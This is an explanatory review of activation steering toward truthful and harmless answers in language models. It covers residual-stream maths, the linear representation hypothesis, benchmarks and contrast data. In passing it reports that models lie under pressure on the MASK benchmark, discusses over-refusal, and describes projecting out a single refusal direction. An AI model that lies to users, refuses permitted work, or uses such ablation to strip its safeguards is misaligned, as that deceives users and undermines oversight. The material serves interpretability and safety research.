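# The linear representation hypothesis and inference-time steering of language models toward truthful and harmless answers

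## Hidden states, directions and the two goals

Activation steering changes what a large language model writes by altering its internal vectors while it runs. The model's weights, the numbers set during training, stay the same. It draws on the linear representation hypothesis, the claim that language models encode concepts as directions in the space of these vectors. If truthfulness has such a direction, pushing the vectors along it should make the answers more truthful. Similarly, a direction for harmfulness or refusal should give some control over dangerous answers.

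Two papers gave the field much of its method and vocabulary. *Inference-Time Intervention* (Li, Patel and colleagues, 2023) used steering to get more truthful answers from Meta's LLaMA models, and *Representation Engineering* (Zou, Phan and colleagues, 2023) applied related methods to honesty, harmlessness, power-seeking and many other concepts. *Taxonomy, Opportunities, and Challenges of Representation Engineering for Large Language Models* (Wehner, Abdelnabi and colleagues, 2025) surveyed more than 130 papers, over 100 of which had come out within the previous year.

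### How a transformer produces text

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The models discussed here are transformers, which first replace each token with its embedding, a vector (list of numbers) from a table learned in training. According to *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021), these vectors range in length from hundreds of numbers in small models to tens of thousands in large ones. Gaperon, the model studied in *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* (2026), has vectors of 4,096 numbers and passes them through 32 layers.

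Each layer takes the current vector, computes a new one from it, and adds the result to what was there before. In the notation of the textbook *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), the vector after layer $\ell$ is

$$h_\ell = h_{\ell-1} + \mathcal{F}_\ell(h_{\ell-1}),$$

where $\mathcal{F}_\ell$ stands for everything the layer computes. The vector $h_\ell$, which the model holds for one token at one layer, is a hidden state or activation. After the last layer $L$ it equals the embedding plus the sum of all the layers' contributions:

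$$h_L = x_{\text{embed}} + \sum_{\ell=1}^{L} \Delta h_\ell.$$

This running sum is the residual stream. Elhage and colleagues compare it to a communication channel, because it does no processing of its own and whatever a layer adds to it persists unless a later layer deletes it.

Each layer has an attention block and a feed-forward block. The attention block consists of several attention heads working side by side, and it is the only place where information passes from one token to another. Take the words "The capital of France is". At the word "is", a head computes a weight for that word and for every word before it, and the weights sum to one. It multiplies the hidden state of each of those words by learned matrices, takes the weighted sum, and adds the outcome to the residual stream at "is". Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024), in *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based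 Language Models*, write the output of a head at position $i$ as

$$\sum_{j \le i} a_{ij}\, x_j W_V W_O.$$

Here $x_j$ is the hidden state at position $j$, $a_{ij}$ is the weight on it, and the two matrices determine what the head reads and where in the stream it writes it. If the weight on "France" is large, the head moves information about France to the position of "is". Since the heads' outputs are added together, a researcher can alter one head's contribution and leave the others alone, as Li and colleagues did.

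The feed-forward block works on each position separately. It multiplies the hidden state by a matrix, applies a non-linear function to each entry, multiplies by a second matrix and adds the result to the residual stream.

The model multiplies the last position's final hidden state by an unembedding matrix, which gives a score, or logit, for every token in the vocabulary. The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities by exponentiating each one and dividing by the sum of the exponentials. With only two candidate tokens and logits of 2 and 0, the probabilities are about 88% and 12%. The model uses these probabilities to select a token, appends it to the text and runs again. Each position can attend only to itself and earlier positions, so only the last position's hidden state can draw on the whole prompt, which is why researchers often collect their vectors there.

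*How the Residual Stream is (Not) Linear*, a note on a Columbia University website, explains why a vector inserted at layer 10 will not reach the output intact. The later layers receive the altered hidden state as their input. Their non-linear functions, and the normalisation step that rescales vectors, then change what those layers contribute in ways that no simple formula predicts. Elhage and colleagues wrote of the stream's "deeply linear structure", which fairly describes the sum itself but guarantees nothing about the effect of an intervention halfway through. Whether steering works therefore has to be tested by experiment.

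### Vectors, projection and cosine similarity

A two-dimensional example is enough to show what steering does to a hidden state. In this example, the hidden state is an arrow from the origin to the point (2, 1), and an arrow from the origin to (3, 4) represents truthfulness. The truthfulness arrow has length 5, so dividing both of its entries by 5 gives (0.6, 0.8), which points the same way and has length 1. An arrow of length 1 is called a unit vector, and it is a convenient way to write down a direction because unit vectors differ only in direction.

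The dot product of two vectors is the sum of the products of their matching entries. Here it is 2 × 0.6 + 1 × 0.8 = 2. When one vector is a unit vector, the dot product is how far the other extends along it, so the hidden state extends 2 units in the truthful direction. A negative value would mean that it extended in the opposite direction, and zero would mean that the two vectors were at right angles. Zou and colleagues use the dot product as a readout, taking a larger value to mean that more of the concept is present.

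Multiplying the unit vector by that number gives the projection, (1.2, 1.6), which is the part of the hidden state that lies along the direction. The remainder is (0.8, −0.6), at right angles to it. Steering by addition adds a multiple of the direction. Adding 3 units moves the hidden state to (3.8, 3.4), and the readout goes from 2 to 5 while the remainder stays exactly as it was. Steering by projecting out, which researchers also call ablation, subtracts the projection and leaves only (0.8, −0.6), with a readout of zero. For a hidden state $h$, a unit direction $v$ and a strength $\alpha$, the results are

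$$h + \alpha v \quad\text{(addition)}, \qquad h - (h \cdot v)\,v \quad\text{(projecting out)}.$$

Cosine similarity is the dot product of two vectors divided by the product of their lengths. It depends only on the angle between them and runs from −1 (opposite) through 0 (right angles) to 1 (the same direction). For the hidden state and the truthfulness arrow, it is about 0.89. Researchers use it mostly to check whether two directions found from different data are the same. In 4,096 dimensions, two directions picked at random typically have a cosine within a few hundredths of zero, so a cosine of 0.3 is far more than chance would produce, even though it would look small in a drawing. This comparison is rough because real hidden states do not spread evenly over all directions.

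### "Inference-time" and "training-free"

Inference means running a trained model. An inference-time method acts while the model produces its answer, and an operator can adjust its strength or turn it off for each request. Fine-tuning instead trains the model further, which changes its weights for every later request.

The label "training-free" is slightly misleading because, although the model's weights do not change, somebody still has to find the direction, usually from examples. Li and colleagues fitted a simple classifier to the hidden activations using 5,918 question-and-answer pairs labelled true or false, though they say that as few as 40 samples can be enough. Zou and colleagues typically needed between 5 and 128 examples and could compute a direction without labels, but that computation does not determine which end of the line is "true". In one experiment, they used 25 labelled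 science questions to settle this and to choose the best layer. These methods therefore tend to need a small amount of supervision, and the source of the examples matters when the same researchers report a test score.

### Truthfulness and honesty

The word "truthful" covers two goals that can come apart. Evans, Cotton-Barratt and colleagues (2021), in *Truthful AI*, explain the difference with a system that states "It's a bird". The system is truthful if the thing is a bird, and honest if the system believes that it is a bird. They add the term "undeluded" for a system whose beliefs are true. For any statement $S$:

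- Truthful: if the system states $S$, then $S$ is true.
- Honest: if the system states $S$, then it believes $S$.
- Undeluded: if the system believes $S$, then $S$ is true.

It follows that an honest system can still be wrong, but one that is honest and has no false beliefs is truthful. A system that never states anything also counts as perfectly truthful and perfectly honest, which affects how these two properties should be scored.

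Evans and colleagues prefer truthfulness as a public standard because it can be checked against the facts alone, whereas checking honesty requires knowing what an AI system believes, and it is not obvious that every system has beliefs in a usable sense. They also worry that rewarding honesty alone could push a system to believe convenient falsehoods. Honesty is still hard to leave out of an account of steering. Zou and colleagues divide untruthful answers into capability failures, where the model reports a mistaken belief, and dishonesty, where the answer departs from the belief. A direction that only separates true statements from false ones adds no new facts, so it is unlikely to correct a capability failure, but it might make the model's answers better match what it represents as true.

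*The MASK Benchmark* (Ren, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) measures honesty separately from accuracy. Each of its 1,500 examples contains a prompt that gives the model a reason to lie about some fact, together with neutral questions about the same fact. The benchmark treats the answer a model gives consistently without pressure as its belief. An answer under pressure counts as a lie if it contradicts that belief, but an evasive answer does not. Accuracy is scored by comparing the belief with the truth. None of the models in the main comparison was openly honest on more than 46% of examples. Across 27 models, those with more training compute were more accurate (a rank correlation of 0.87) but tended to be less honest (−0.60). The models date from early 2025 or before, so the percentages are out of date, but the opposite signs of the correlations are still the best reason to distinguish honesty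 from accuracy. Ren and colleagues infer belief from answers, while steering researchers usually try to read it from hidden states, and the two methods may disagree.

### How TruthfulQA works

Much of the evidence on steering toward truth comes from a single benchmark, *TruthfulQA* (Lin, Hilton and Evans, 2021), which has 817 questions in 38 categories, including health, law, finance and politics. The questions invite "imitative falsehoods", false answers that are common in human writing and that a model trained to imitate that writing is therefore likely to repeat. When asked whether coughing can stop a heart attack, OpenAI's GPT-3 answered that it can help. Lin and colleagues tested their first questions on the largest GPT-3 model and discarded those it consistently got right, which left 437. They then wrote 380 similar questions without testing them. The benchmark is therefore a deliberately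 narrow test of whether models resist popular misconceptions.

The standard of truth is strict, so a claim that holds only within a tradition, such as one about the personalities of Libras, counts as false. "No comment" and "I don't know" count as truthful because they assert nothing false. A model could therefore get a perfect score for truthfulness by declining every question, so Lin and colleagues also score whether an answer is informative, meaning that it reduces the uncertainty the question raised.

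In the free-answer track, the model writes a sentence and a judge marks it for truth and informativeness. A human participant with internet access gave true answers 94% of the time and answers that were both true and informative 87% of the time. The best of the original models scored 58% and 21%. Because human marking is expensive, Lin and colleagues fine-tuned a version of GPT-3 to judge truth automatically. It matched human verdicts 90 to 96% of the time on answers from models not included in its training data. That judge is no longer available, and substitutes such as a pair built on Llama 3 and released on Hugging Face have replaced it, so older and newer scores may come from different judges.

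In the multiple-choice track, researchers compute the probability the model assigns to each reference answer, given the question, and the model writes nothing. Lin and colleagues measured the share of probability assigned to the true answers. Li and colleagues instead counted a question as correct when the truthful answer ranked first, and researchers call a version of this MC1. Multiple-choice scores don't measure informativeness, and they can improve without any change in what the model would write.

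Steering papers mostly report a combined score, true\*informative, which Li and colleagues describe as the product of the truthfulness and informativeness scores. A model that is truthful on 90% of questions and informative on 50% gets 45%. Multiplying the two averages can give a different result from the share of answers that are both true and informative. If a model says "No comment" to half the questions and gives a confident falsehood to the other half, both averages are 50% and their product is 25%, but no answer is both true and informative. The combined score is still a far better measure than truthfulness alone, though critics have questioned how much we can learn about newer models from the benchmark.

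### Harmful content and refusal

Harmlessness involves a similar distinction, between harmful content and refusal. Harmful content is a property of what the model writes, such as workable instructions for a weapon or a stream of abuse, while refusal is the act of declining a request. A model can comply with a dangerous request too incompetently to cause harm, and it can refuse an innocent one, which is called over-refusal. Models also seem to represent the difference internally. *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* presents evidence for two distinct directions. Steering along the harmfulness direction can lead a model to treat harmless instructions as harmful, whereas steering along the refusal direction tends to produce a refusal without reversing the model's judgement of the request.

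The simplest measure of refusal is a search for stock phrases. Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, count a reply as a refusal if it contains "I'm sorry", "I cannot", "As an AI" or one of several similar phrases anywhere in the text. *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs* (2025) uses a similar list but checks only the beginning of the reply. If a reply gives full instructions and closes with "As an AI, I advise caution", the first rule counts it as a refusal and the second as compliance. Arditi and colleagues therefore add a safety score, which uses Meta's classifier Llama Guard 2 to judge whether the reply is safe. *SORRY-Bench* (2024) uses a judge model to decide more specifically whether the reply contains content that directly helps with the unsafe request. A polite but irrelevant answer therefore counts as non-compliance even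 though it has none of the stock phrases.

Each of these measures needs a set of requests. HarmBench is a common framework for testing whether models refuse harmful requests, and XSTest is a suite for detecting exaggerated caution. Without a test like XSTest, a model that refused everything would look ideal. *When Refusal Looks Safe* (2026), which is about safety classifiers that rely on refusal cues as a shortcut, cites both HarmBench and XSTest.

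For abusive language, researchers have mostly relied on toxicity scores from Perspective, a free tool that Google's incubator Jigsaw built to moderate online comments. Perspective's engineering lead, Lucy Vasserman, said in Tech Brew's *How Google’s forum moderation tool makes AI chatbots nicer* (2023) that Google, Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic had all used it to evaluate model output. The service ends on December 31, 2026, according to Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period*. After that, nobody will be able to rerun the older toxicity experiments with Perspective.

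### The steps of a steering experiment

Wehner and colleagues describe the work as a pipeline: identify how a model represents a concept, choose a form for that representation (usually a vector), and use it to control the output. In practice, there are more steps. A researcher first chooses the concept and defines it precisely, because examples of true and false sentences will not yield the same direction as examples of a model lying and telling the truth. The researcher then computes a direction from the hidden states those examples produce, and checks that it also identifies the concept in a different kind of material, since it may only reflect a quirk of the examples. Next, the researcher chooses where and how strongly to apply the direction while the model writes. Finally, the researcher tests whether steering improves on the unsteered model and on simpler remedies such as a better prompt.

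The last step is to measure the intervention's side effects. Li and colleagues compared the model's next-token probabilities on ordinary web text before and after the intervention, so that they could report how much the rest of its behaviour had changed alongside the rise in truthfulness.

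## What the linear representation hypothesis claims and what it permits

The linear representation hypothesis has several versions, some much stronger than others. A proof or experiment that supports one version often has no bearing on the others.

### From word arithmetic to features

The idea is older than the transformer. Mikolov, Yih and Zweig (2013), in *Linguistic Regularities in Continuous Space Word Representations*, studied the word vectors that a recurrent network, an earlier kind of language model, had learned from 320 million words of broadcast news. Pairs of words in the same relation turned out to differ by roughly the same vector. For example, "apple" minus "apples" was close to "car" minus "cars". This makes it possible to solve analogies by arithmetic. To complete "man is to king as woman is to ...", one computes

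$$x_{\text{king}} - x_{\text{man}} + x_{\text{woman}}$$

and looks for the word whose vector has the highest cosine similarity to the result, which lands very close to "queen".

On 8,000 grammatical analogies, such as "see is to saw as return is to ...", the method got 39.6% right with vectors of 1,600 numbers and 16.2% with vectors of 80. Guessing would have scored a fraction of a percent, so the regularity was real but only approximate. Accuracy also varied with the test. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026) reports that GloVe, a later set of word vectors, scored 75% on one collection of analogies and under 30% on a larger one.

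Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, carried the idea over from word vectors to the hidden states of neural networks in general. They call a property of the input, such as being in French, a feature, and they split the hypothesis into two parts. The first is decomposability: one can describe a hidden state in terms of features that make sense independently of each other. The second is linearity: each feature $i$ has its own direction $W_i$, and the hidden state is the sum

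$$h = x_1 W_1 + x_2 W_2 + x_3 W_3 + \dots$$

where $x_i$ is how strongly feature $i$ is present. The features themselves can be complicated functions of the text. There is nothing linear about working out whether a sentence is sarcastic, and only the final step, from the features to the hidden state, has to be linear.

They expect this mainly because a typical layer starts by multiplying its input by a matrix. If an earlier layer has stored a feature along a direction, a single neuron in the next layer can detect it with a dot product, while a feature stored another way would take more steps to recover. This makes linear storage plausible but doesn't prove that trained language models use it. The paper nonetheless made the term popular. Lee and colleagues found five papers using the phrase "linear representation hypothesis" up to the end of 2022, some of them in psychology and with a different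 meaning, and 447 new ones in 2025.

### The strong and weak forms

"Networks represent features as directions" could be a statement about every feature or about some of them. Smith (2024), in *The "Strong" Feature Hypothesis Could Be Wrong*, drew the distinction that most later work uses:

- Strong form: all the features that a network uses are linear directions.
- Weak form: some of the features that a network uses are linear directions.

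*Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) slightly relaxes both forms of the hypothesis, so that the strong form covers "all or the vast majority" of features and the weak form requires only approximate directions.

Smith, who works on interpretability at Google DeepMind, considers the weak form well supported and the strong form speculative. Finding many linear features adds little support for the strong form, because researchers have mostly looked for linear features. Smith also doubts that everything a model can do relies on an explicit representation. A chess-playing network might move its knights correctly by using many heuristics, without representing the rule anywhere in its hidden state. If a model flattered its users in a similar way, there might be no flattery direction to remove.

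One clear counterexample is enough to refute the strong form. The weak form is almost impossible to refute, as Lee and colleagues complain, because its defenders can always reply that a feature not represented linearly isn't one of the "some" it covers.

### Three meanings of "linear"

Smith's distinction concerns how many features are linear. Park, Choe and Veitch (2024), in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models*, asked what it means for even one concept to be linear, and found three answers in the literature:

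- Shared subspace: the differences "woman" minus "man", "queen" minus "king" and so on all lie along one line.
- Measurement: a linear probe, which is a linear classifier trained on hidden states, can read off the value of the concept.
- Intervention: adding a suitable vector changes the concept and leaves other concepts alone.

Steering needs directions that change a concept, but much of the evidence researchers cite for such directions comes from probes. A direction that is good for reading a concept may not be good for changing it. Park and colleagues set out to find when the first kind of direction yields the second.

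"The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models" defines a concept by pairs of outputs that differ only in that concept. For male and female, the pairs include "man" and "woman", and "king" and "queen". Two concepts are causally separable if they can vary independently. Gender and English-versus-French are causally separable, because "king", "queen", "roi" and "reine" all exist. English-versus-French and English-versus-Russian are not, because a word can't change from English to both French and Russian at once.

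### Why steering is exactly linear at the last layer

Let $h$ be the hidden state that the model multiplies by the unembedding matrix, and let $u_a$ be the row of that matrix for token $a$. The token's logit is then $u_a \cdot h$, and the softmax gives it the probability

$$P(a) = \frac{e^{u_a \cdot h}}{\sum_t e^{u_t \cdot h}}.$$

Dividing the probability of token $a$ by that of token $b$ cancels the sum, which is the same for both. Taking the logarithm gives the log-odds between the two tokens:

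$$\log \frac{P(a)}{P(b)} = (u_a - u_b) \cdot h.$$

Now steer by addition, replacing $h$ with $h + \alpha d$. The log-odds become

$$(u_a - u_b) \cdot h + \alpha\,(u_a - u_b) \cdot d,$$

so steering has changed them by exactly $\alpha\,(u_a - u_b) \cdot d$. The hidden state doesn't appear in this term, which means that the change is the same for every prompt.

Suppose $u_a - u_b = (1, 2)$, $d = (0.6, 0.8)$ and $\alpha = 0.5$. The dot product is 0.6 + 1.6 = 2.2, and half of that is 1.1. If the model is choosing only between tokens $a$ and $b$, and the probability of $a$ is 0.40 before steering, the log-odds of $a$ are about −0.41. Steering raises them to about 0.69, a probability of 0.67. Applying the same steering again adds another 1.1 to the log-odds but raises the probability only to 0.86. The effect is therefore linear in log-odds and not in probability. This calculation holds only for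 a vector added immediately before the unembedding matrix, after any final normalisation.

This algebra works for any vector $d$, including a random one, so a straight line on a plot of log-odds is no evidence that $d$ represents a concept. A concept direction must also have a positive dot product with $u_a - u_b$ for every pair that expresses the concept, and a dot product of zero for pairs that express a causally separable concept. Park and colleagues proved that adding such a vector raises the probability of the target concept and leaves the probabilities of causally separable concepts unchanged.

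To illustrate the second condition, let (1, 2) be "queen" minus "king", and let (4, −3) be "King" minus "king", a difference of capitalisation. The direction (0.6, 0.8) has a dot product of 2.4 − 2.4 = 0 with the capitalisation vector, so steering along it changes gender without affecting capitalisation. One could also steer along (1, 2), the vector used in the log-odds formula to read gender from the hidden state. Scaled to length 1 and applied at the same strength, it raises the gender log-odds by 1.12, slightly more than (0.6, 0.8) does. But it also lowers the capitalisation log-odds by 0.45, so the best vector for reading a concept is not the best one for changing that concept alone.

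Park and colleagues connect the two by replacing the ordinary dot product. Their starting point is that training does not fix the coordinates of the final hidden state. One could double the first entry of every hidden state, halve the first entry of every unembedding vector, and get exactly the same probabilities. The angles would change, however. In the example, the cosine between the steering vector and the reading vector would fall from 0.98 to 0.74. They therefore define a causal inner product, $\langle x, y \rangle = x^\top M y$, with the matrix $M$ chosen so that causally separable concepts come out at right angles. Multiplying a concept's reading vector by $M$ then gives its steering vector. For the two concepts above, a suitable matrix is

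$$M = \begin{pmatrix} 13 & 10 \\ 10 & 17 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad M \begin{pmatrix} 1 \\ 2 \end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix} 33 \\ 44 \end{pmatrix},$$

and (33, 44) points the same way as (0.6, 0.8).

Nobody can list every concept in a real model, so Park and colleagues estimate $M$ from the vocabulary, as the inverse of the covariance matrix of the unembedding vectors. This assumes that, for a word picked at random, knowing the value of one concept reveals little about a causally separable one. For instance, knowing that a word is French hardly helps to guess whether it refers to a man. Even under this assumption, a family of matrices remains possible, and Park and colleagues chose the simplest without a principled reason to prefer it.

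They tested the theory on 27 concepts in the 7-billion-parameter version of Meta's LLaMA-2. To avoid circularity, they compared each word pair with a direction computed from the other pairs. For 26 of the concepts, the pairs lined up with the direction much better than random word pairs did. The exception was the relation between a thing and its parts. The direction for French versus Spanish also separated Wikipedia passages in the two languages, while the gender direction did not. In one test with the prompt "Long live the", as the steering strength rose from 0 to 0.4, "queen" became the most likely next word and "king" dropped out of the top five.

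### Right angles by chance

Park and colleagues also reported that most causally separable concepts were nearly orthogonal under their inner product, and they took this as a sign that the inner product reflects meaning. Golechha, Bushnaq and colleagues (2025), in *Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models*, object that almost anything would look orthogonal under it. Two random directions in $n$ dimensions typically have a cosine of size $1/\sqrt{n}$, which is about 0.02 for the 2,048 dimensions of Google's Gemma-2B. Using this inner product is also equivalent to first whitening the vocabulary vectors (multiplying them by the inverse square root of their covariance matrix), which makes them even closer to orthogonal.

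*The Geometry of Categorical and Hierarchical Concepts in Large Language Models* (Park, Choe and colleagues, 2025), a follow-up paper that uses the same inner product, extended the theory to concepts with no natural opposite, such as whether a text is about an animal. Golechha and colleagues reran this paper's analysis with categories made of unrelated objects and found the same right angles. They found them again after replacing the unembedding matrix with a random, untrained one. The directions for joy and sadness were also orthogonal, although one would expect them to point in opposite directions.

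Orthogonality is therefore little evidence that a model has learned to keep concepts apart. The result on held-out word pairs still holds, because their alignment was well above the near-zero level expected by chance. But Golechha and colleagues raise a second difficulty that matters more for steering toward truth. The 2024 theory needs pairs of single tokens that differ in one concept, and it is unclear what the pairs for truthfulness or sycophancy would be. For example, a true answer can begin with "Yes" or "No".

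### The gap between proof and practice

Steering usually acts on middle layers, which the proofs do not cover. Park and colleagues say that they do not address the activations of intermediate layers. Lee and colleagues identify the same restriction in the other main theoretical papers and warn against citing any of them to support claims about earlier layers.

A little calculus shows what goes missing. Let $g(h)$ be the log-odds between two tokens as a function of the hidden state at some middle layer, with all the later layers included in $g$. For a small push,

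$$g(h + \alpha d) \approx g(h) + \alpha\, \nabla g(h) \cdot d,$$

where the gradient $\nabla g(h)$ is the vector of slopes of $g$ at $h$. At the last layer the gradient is $u_a - u_b$ wherever one starts. At a middle layer it depends on $h$, so the same steering vector can have a large effect on one prompt, a small one on the next and the opposite one on a third. The formula is also only an approximation, and it gets worse as $\alpha$ grows.

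At every layer, adding $\alpha$ times a unit vector to the hidden state raises the readout along that vector by exactly $\alpha$. Lee and colleagues use this relation to link measurement with intervention at layers before the last. But the relation only describes the hidden state at the moment of the change, and does not show whether later layers will respond to it.

In experiments, steering has nonetheless tended to work best in the middle layers. Lee and colleagues cite work on steering sentiment and reducing toxicity in which the effect peaked in the middle layers and then declined. They also describe a 2025 study of hallucination, refusal, sycophancy, truthfulness and other behaviours, in which probing and steering were most effective at the 15th layer of a 28-layer model. They list the reason as an open problem. For steering, part of the reason may be that a vector added at the very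 end can only raise or lower the scores of particular next tokens, while one added earlier can still influence what the remaining layers compute.

### More features than dimensions

A 4,096-dimensional space has at most 4,096 mutually orthogonal directions, and a language model presumably needs more concepts than that. Elhage and colleagues proposed that networks use superposition, storing more features than there are dimensions along directions that are only almost orthogonal. The number of such directions that fit in a space grows exponentially with its dimension. Superposition causes interference, in which one active feature makes others look slightly active too.

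Elhage and colleagues demonstrated superposition with a tiny network that had to represent five features in two dimensions. When the features were often active together, the network gave the two most important ones a dimension each and dropped the other three. When each feature was absent 80% of the time, it stored four features as two pairs of opposites, and at 90% it stored all five, arranged as a pentagon. Superposition is useful when features are sparse, because features that rarely occur together rarely interfere. Elhage and colleagues say it is very unclear how far these results carry over to real networks.

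Under superposition, steering along one feature also changes the readings of others. In the pentagon, neighbouring directions are 72 degrees apart, so moving the hidden state one unit along one feature raises the readings of its two neighbours by 0.31 and lowers those of the other two by 0.81. Overlaps can be far smaller in thousands of dimensions. But steering may push a feature well beyond its normal strength on every token, so sparsity, which usually keeps interference rare, gives less protection.

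Garg, Kleinberg and Peng (2026), in *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store Under the Linear Representation Hypothesis?*, worked out how many dimensions superposition needs. They distinguish linear representation, where the hidden state is a weighted sum of feature vectors, from linear accessibility, where a dot product can recover each feature's value. If at most $k$ of $m$ features are active at once, linear representation with an unrestricted decoder needs only about $k \log(m/k)$ dimensions. If every feature must also be linearly accessible, the number of dimensions needed grows roughly with $k^2$. In both cases, the number of features can still be exponential in the number of dimensions.

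In their analysis, the difference between reading a feature and changing it also applies to any layer where the two assumptions hold. Let $a_i$ be the vector with which the model stores feature $i$, and $b_i$ the probe that reads it. Adding $\alpha a_i$ to the hidden state changes the reading of another feature $j$ by $\alpha\, b_j \cdot a_i$, which must be close to zero if the probes work. Adding the probe's own weights, $\alpha b_i$, changes that reading by $\alpha\, b_j \cdot b_i$, which can be large because, as Garg and colleagues show, accurate probes may be strongly correlated with one another. A vector that tracks how the model stores a concept is therefore a safer choice for steering than the weights of an accurate probe.

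Finding that vector is harder than the notation suggests. *Signatures of Steerability in Activation Space of Language Models* (2026) notes that a direction estimated from a limited set of contrasting examples can also capture other factors that happen to occur with the concept. For example, if the false statements in a dataset are also more surprising than the true ones, the estimated "truth" direction will partly encode surprise.

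Gao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *The Cylindrical Representation Hypothesis for Language Model Steering*, argue that better data would not solve the whole problem. Once independent concepts outnumber dimensions, some must overlap, and changing one of these affects others. In their account, a steering vector has a useful part, which moves a given prompt toward the target concept, and a stray part at right angles to it. Researchers can estimate the size of the stray part, but not whether it will help or hinder steering on that prompt. They report the predicted pattern across 100 concepts and several models. They dispute Park and colleagues' ideal of perfectly independent control but keep the assumption that concepts are fixed directions. If they are right, steering along a direction can work on average and still be unpredictable on a single prompt.

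### Circles and spirals

Some concepts do not fit on a line. In *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2025) found that GPT-2 and Mistral 7B arrange the days of the week in order around a circle, and do the same with the months. They asked Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B questions such as what day comes two days after Monday. Mistral answered 31 of 49 day questions and 125 of 144 month questions correctly. To test whether the models used the circle to answer, Engels and colleagues moved the hidden state to another day's position on it and replaced everything outside the circle with an average. In early layers, this shifted the answer almost as much as swapping in the other day's entire hidden state.

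When the days of the week lie on a circle, no fixed vector can move every day to the next. If Monday is at (1, 0) and the other days are evenly spaced around the unit circle, the step from Monday to Tuesday is about (−0.38, 0.78), while the step from Thursday to Friday is about (0, −0.87), which points nearly the opposite way. Adding the Monday-to-Tuesday step to Thursday moves the hidden state off the circle and slightly back toward Wednesday. The average of all seven steps is zero, so adding it has no effect.

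Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, found that GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and Llama 3.1 8B all represent the numbers from 0 to 99 on a spiral. The spiral combines a straight line, along which the number grows, with circles that repeat every 2, 5, 10 and 100 numbers. The circle of period 2 tracks whether the number is even, and the circle of period 10 tracks its last digit. In GPT-J, they replaced a number's hidden state with the point the spiral predicts and measured how far the model's preference moved toward the correct sum. The spiral scored 7.21, compared with 8.34 for the real hidden state and 3.09 for a polynomial curve with as many terms. On three of five other numerical tasks, the spiral did worse than a generic fit of the same size, so it is probably an incomplete description of how the models represent numbers. Steering along the straight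 line alone would increase the number's overall size without updating its last digit.

These results refute the strong form if "direction" means a single line, but they are less damaging to a broader reading. Engels and colleagues describe their circles as linear in that they lie within a small flat subspace, and non-linear only in that the subspace has more than one dimension. Methods that follow such shapes already exist. *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior* (2026) reports that moving along the curve changes the model's output smoothly from one distribution to another, whereas straight-line steering can have uncontrolled effects on the distribution beyond its average. Truth and refusal are not cyclical like weekdays, so a line is a reasonable first guess for them, but it needs testing.

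### The form that steering needs

Lee and colleagues conclude that the hypothesis cannot be judged true or false until the model, layer, feature and dataset are specified. The definition of the feature matters as much as the other three. In their example, a small model was trained on the board game Othello, and linear probes for black and white pieces in its hidden states were only 62 to 75% accurate. Probes for "my piece" and "your piece" reached 99%. A probe may therefore fail because the researcher chose the wrong concept, and a successful result may not hold for another model.

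Lee and colleagues also require researchers to state whether they are making a claim about formation or about use. A formation claim is that a linear probe can recover the feature, at a given layer and on given data, with an error below a stated tolerance. A use claim is that changing the hidden state in a specified way changes the output as a change in the feature would. A probe can establish formation, but establishing use requires an intervention, because a model may well carry information that does not affect its answers.

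Yao, Li and Liu (2026), in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action*, add that researchers should say which changes of coordinates would leave their claim intact. They treat the hypothesis as a family of claims about different mathematical objects. A steering vector is a displacement and a probe is a rule for measuring, so the two transform differently when the coordinates change, even though a computer stores both as lists of the same length. In one of their examples, Arditi and colleagues computed a single vector for refusal and used it in two ways. Its length affected the result when they added it, but only its direction mattered when they projected it out. Yao and colleagues accept that both interventions worked, but they think the joint conclusion, that there is one refusal direction, is stronger than what either intervention establishes alone.

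Steering requires only the claim about use and the weak form for one concept, at one layer of one model, across the range of prompts on which the operator will steer. A method that steers only refusal can work even if the strong form is false, as the weekday example suggests it is. Exact linearity is also unnecessary. *From Weights to Activations* (2026) says the model must have places where a simple additive change has predictable effects on behaviour. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* likewise holds that partly meeting the ideal conditions is often enough, even though directions drift between layers and are rarely quite orthogonal.

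No theorem covers the middle layers, so researchers have to check this requirement case by case. Lee and colleagues' catalogue includes positive results for truthfulness and honesty in LLaMA-2 models of 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters, and for truthfulness and refusal in Qwen 2.5 7B and LLaMA-2 13B. Each result is specific to the layers and data tested.

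## Collecting contrasting examples and computing a direction

To find a direction, researchers usually run a model on two sets of texts, one that shows the concept and one that doesn't, and compare the hidden states. The comparison also picks up any other consistent difference between the sets, called a confound, as with the surprising false statements mentioned earlier. The formulas for computing a direction are short, so most of the difficulty is in choosing the texts and hidden states.

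### Four kinds of contrast data

The most direct way to find a truth direction is to contrast true and false statements. In *The Geometry of Truth*, Marks and Tegmark (2023) generated these from fixed templates, such as "The city of Tokyo is in Japan", so that sentence structure and subject would hardly vary. But true statements also tend to be more probable text, which is a confound. In LLaMA-2-70B, the correlation between a statement's truth and its log probability was 0.85 for cities and 0.95 for Spanish vocabulary. Inserting "not" reversed the sign, to −0.63 and −0.89. For example, the most probable country after "The city of Paris is not in" is still France, which makes the sentence false. Mixing plain and negated statements therefore weakens the link between truth and probability.

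Contrasting right and wrong answers to the same question keeps the topic constant. For each question, *Sparse-to-Sparse Feature Learning for Cross-Layer Analysis and Steering* (2026) subtracts the average hidden state of the wrong answers from that of the best answer, then averages these differences across questions so that every question counts equally. The right answers may still be longer or more cautious than the wrong ones. *AutoLexSteer* (2026), which builds its contrasts from lists of clue words, discards any pair whose lists differ in length by more than two tokens. This filter and three others reduce 500 candidates to about 130.

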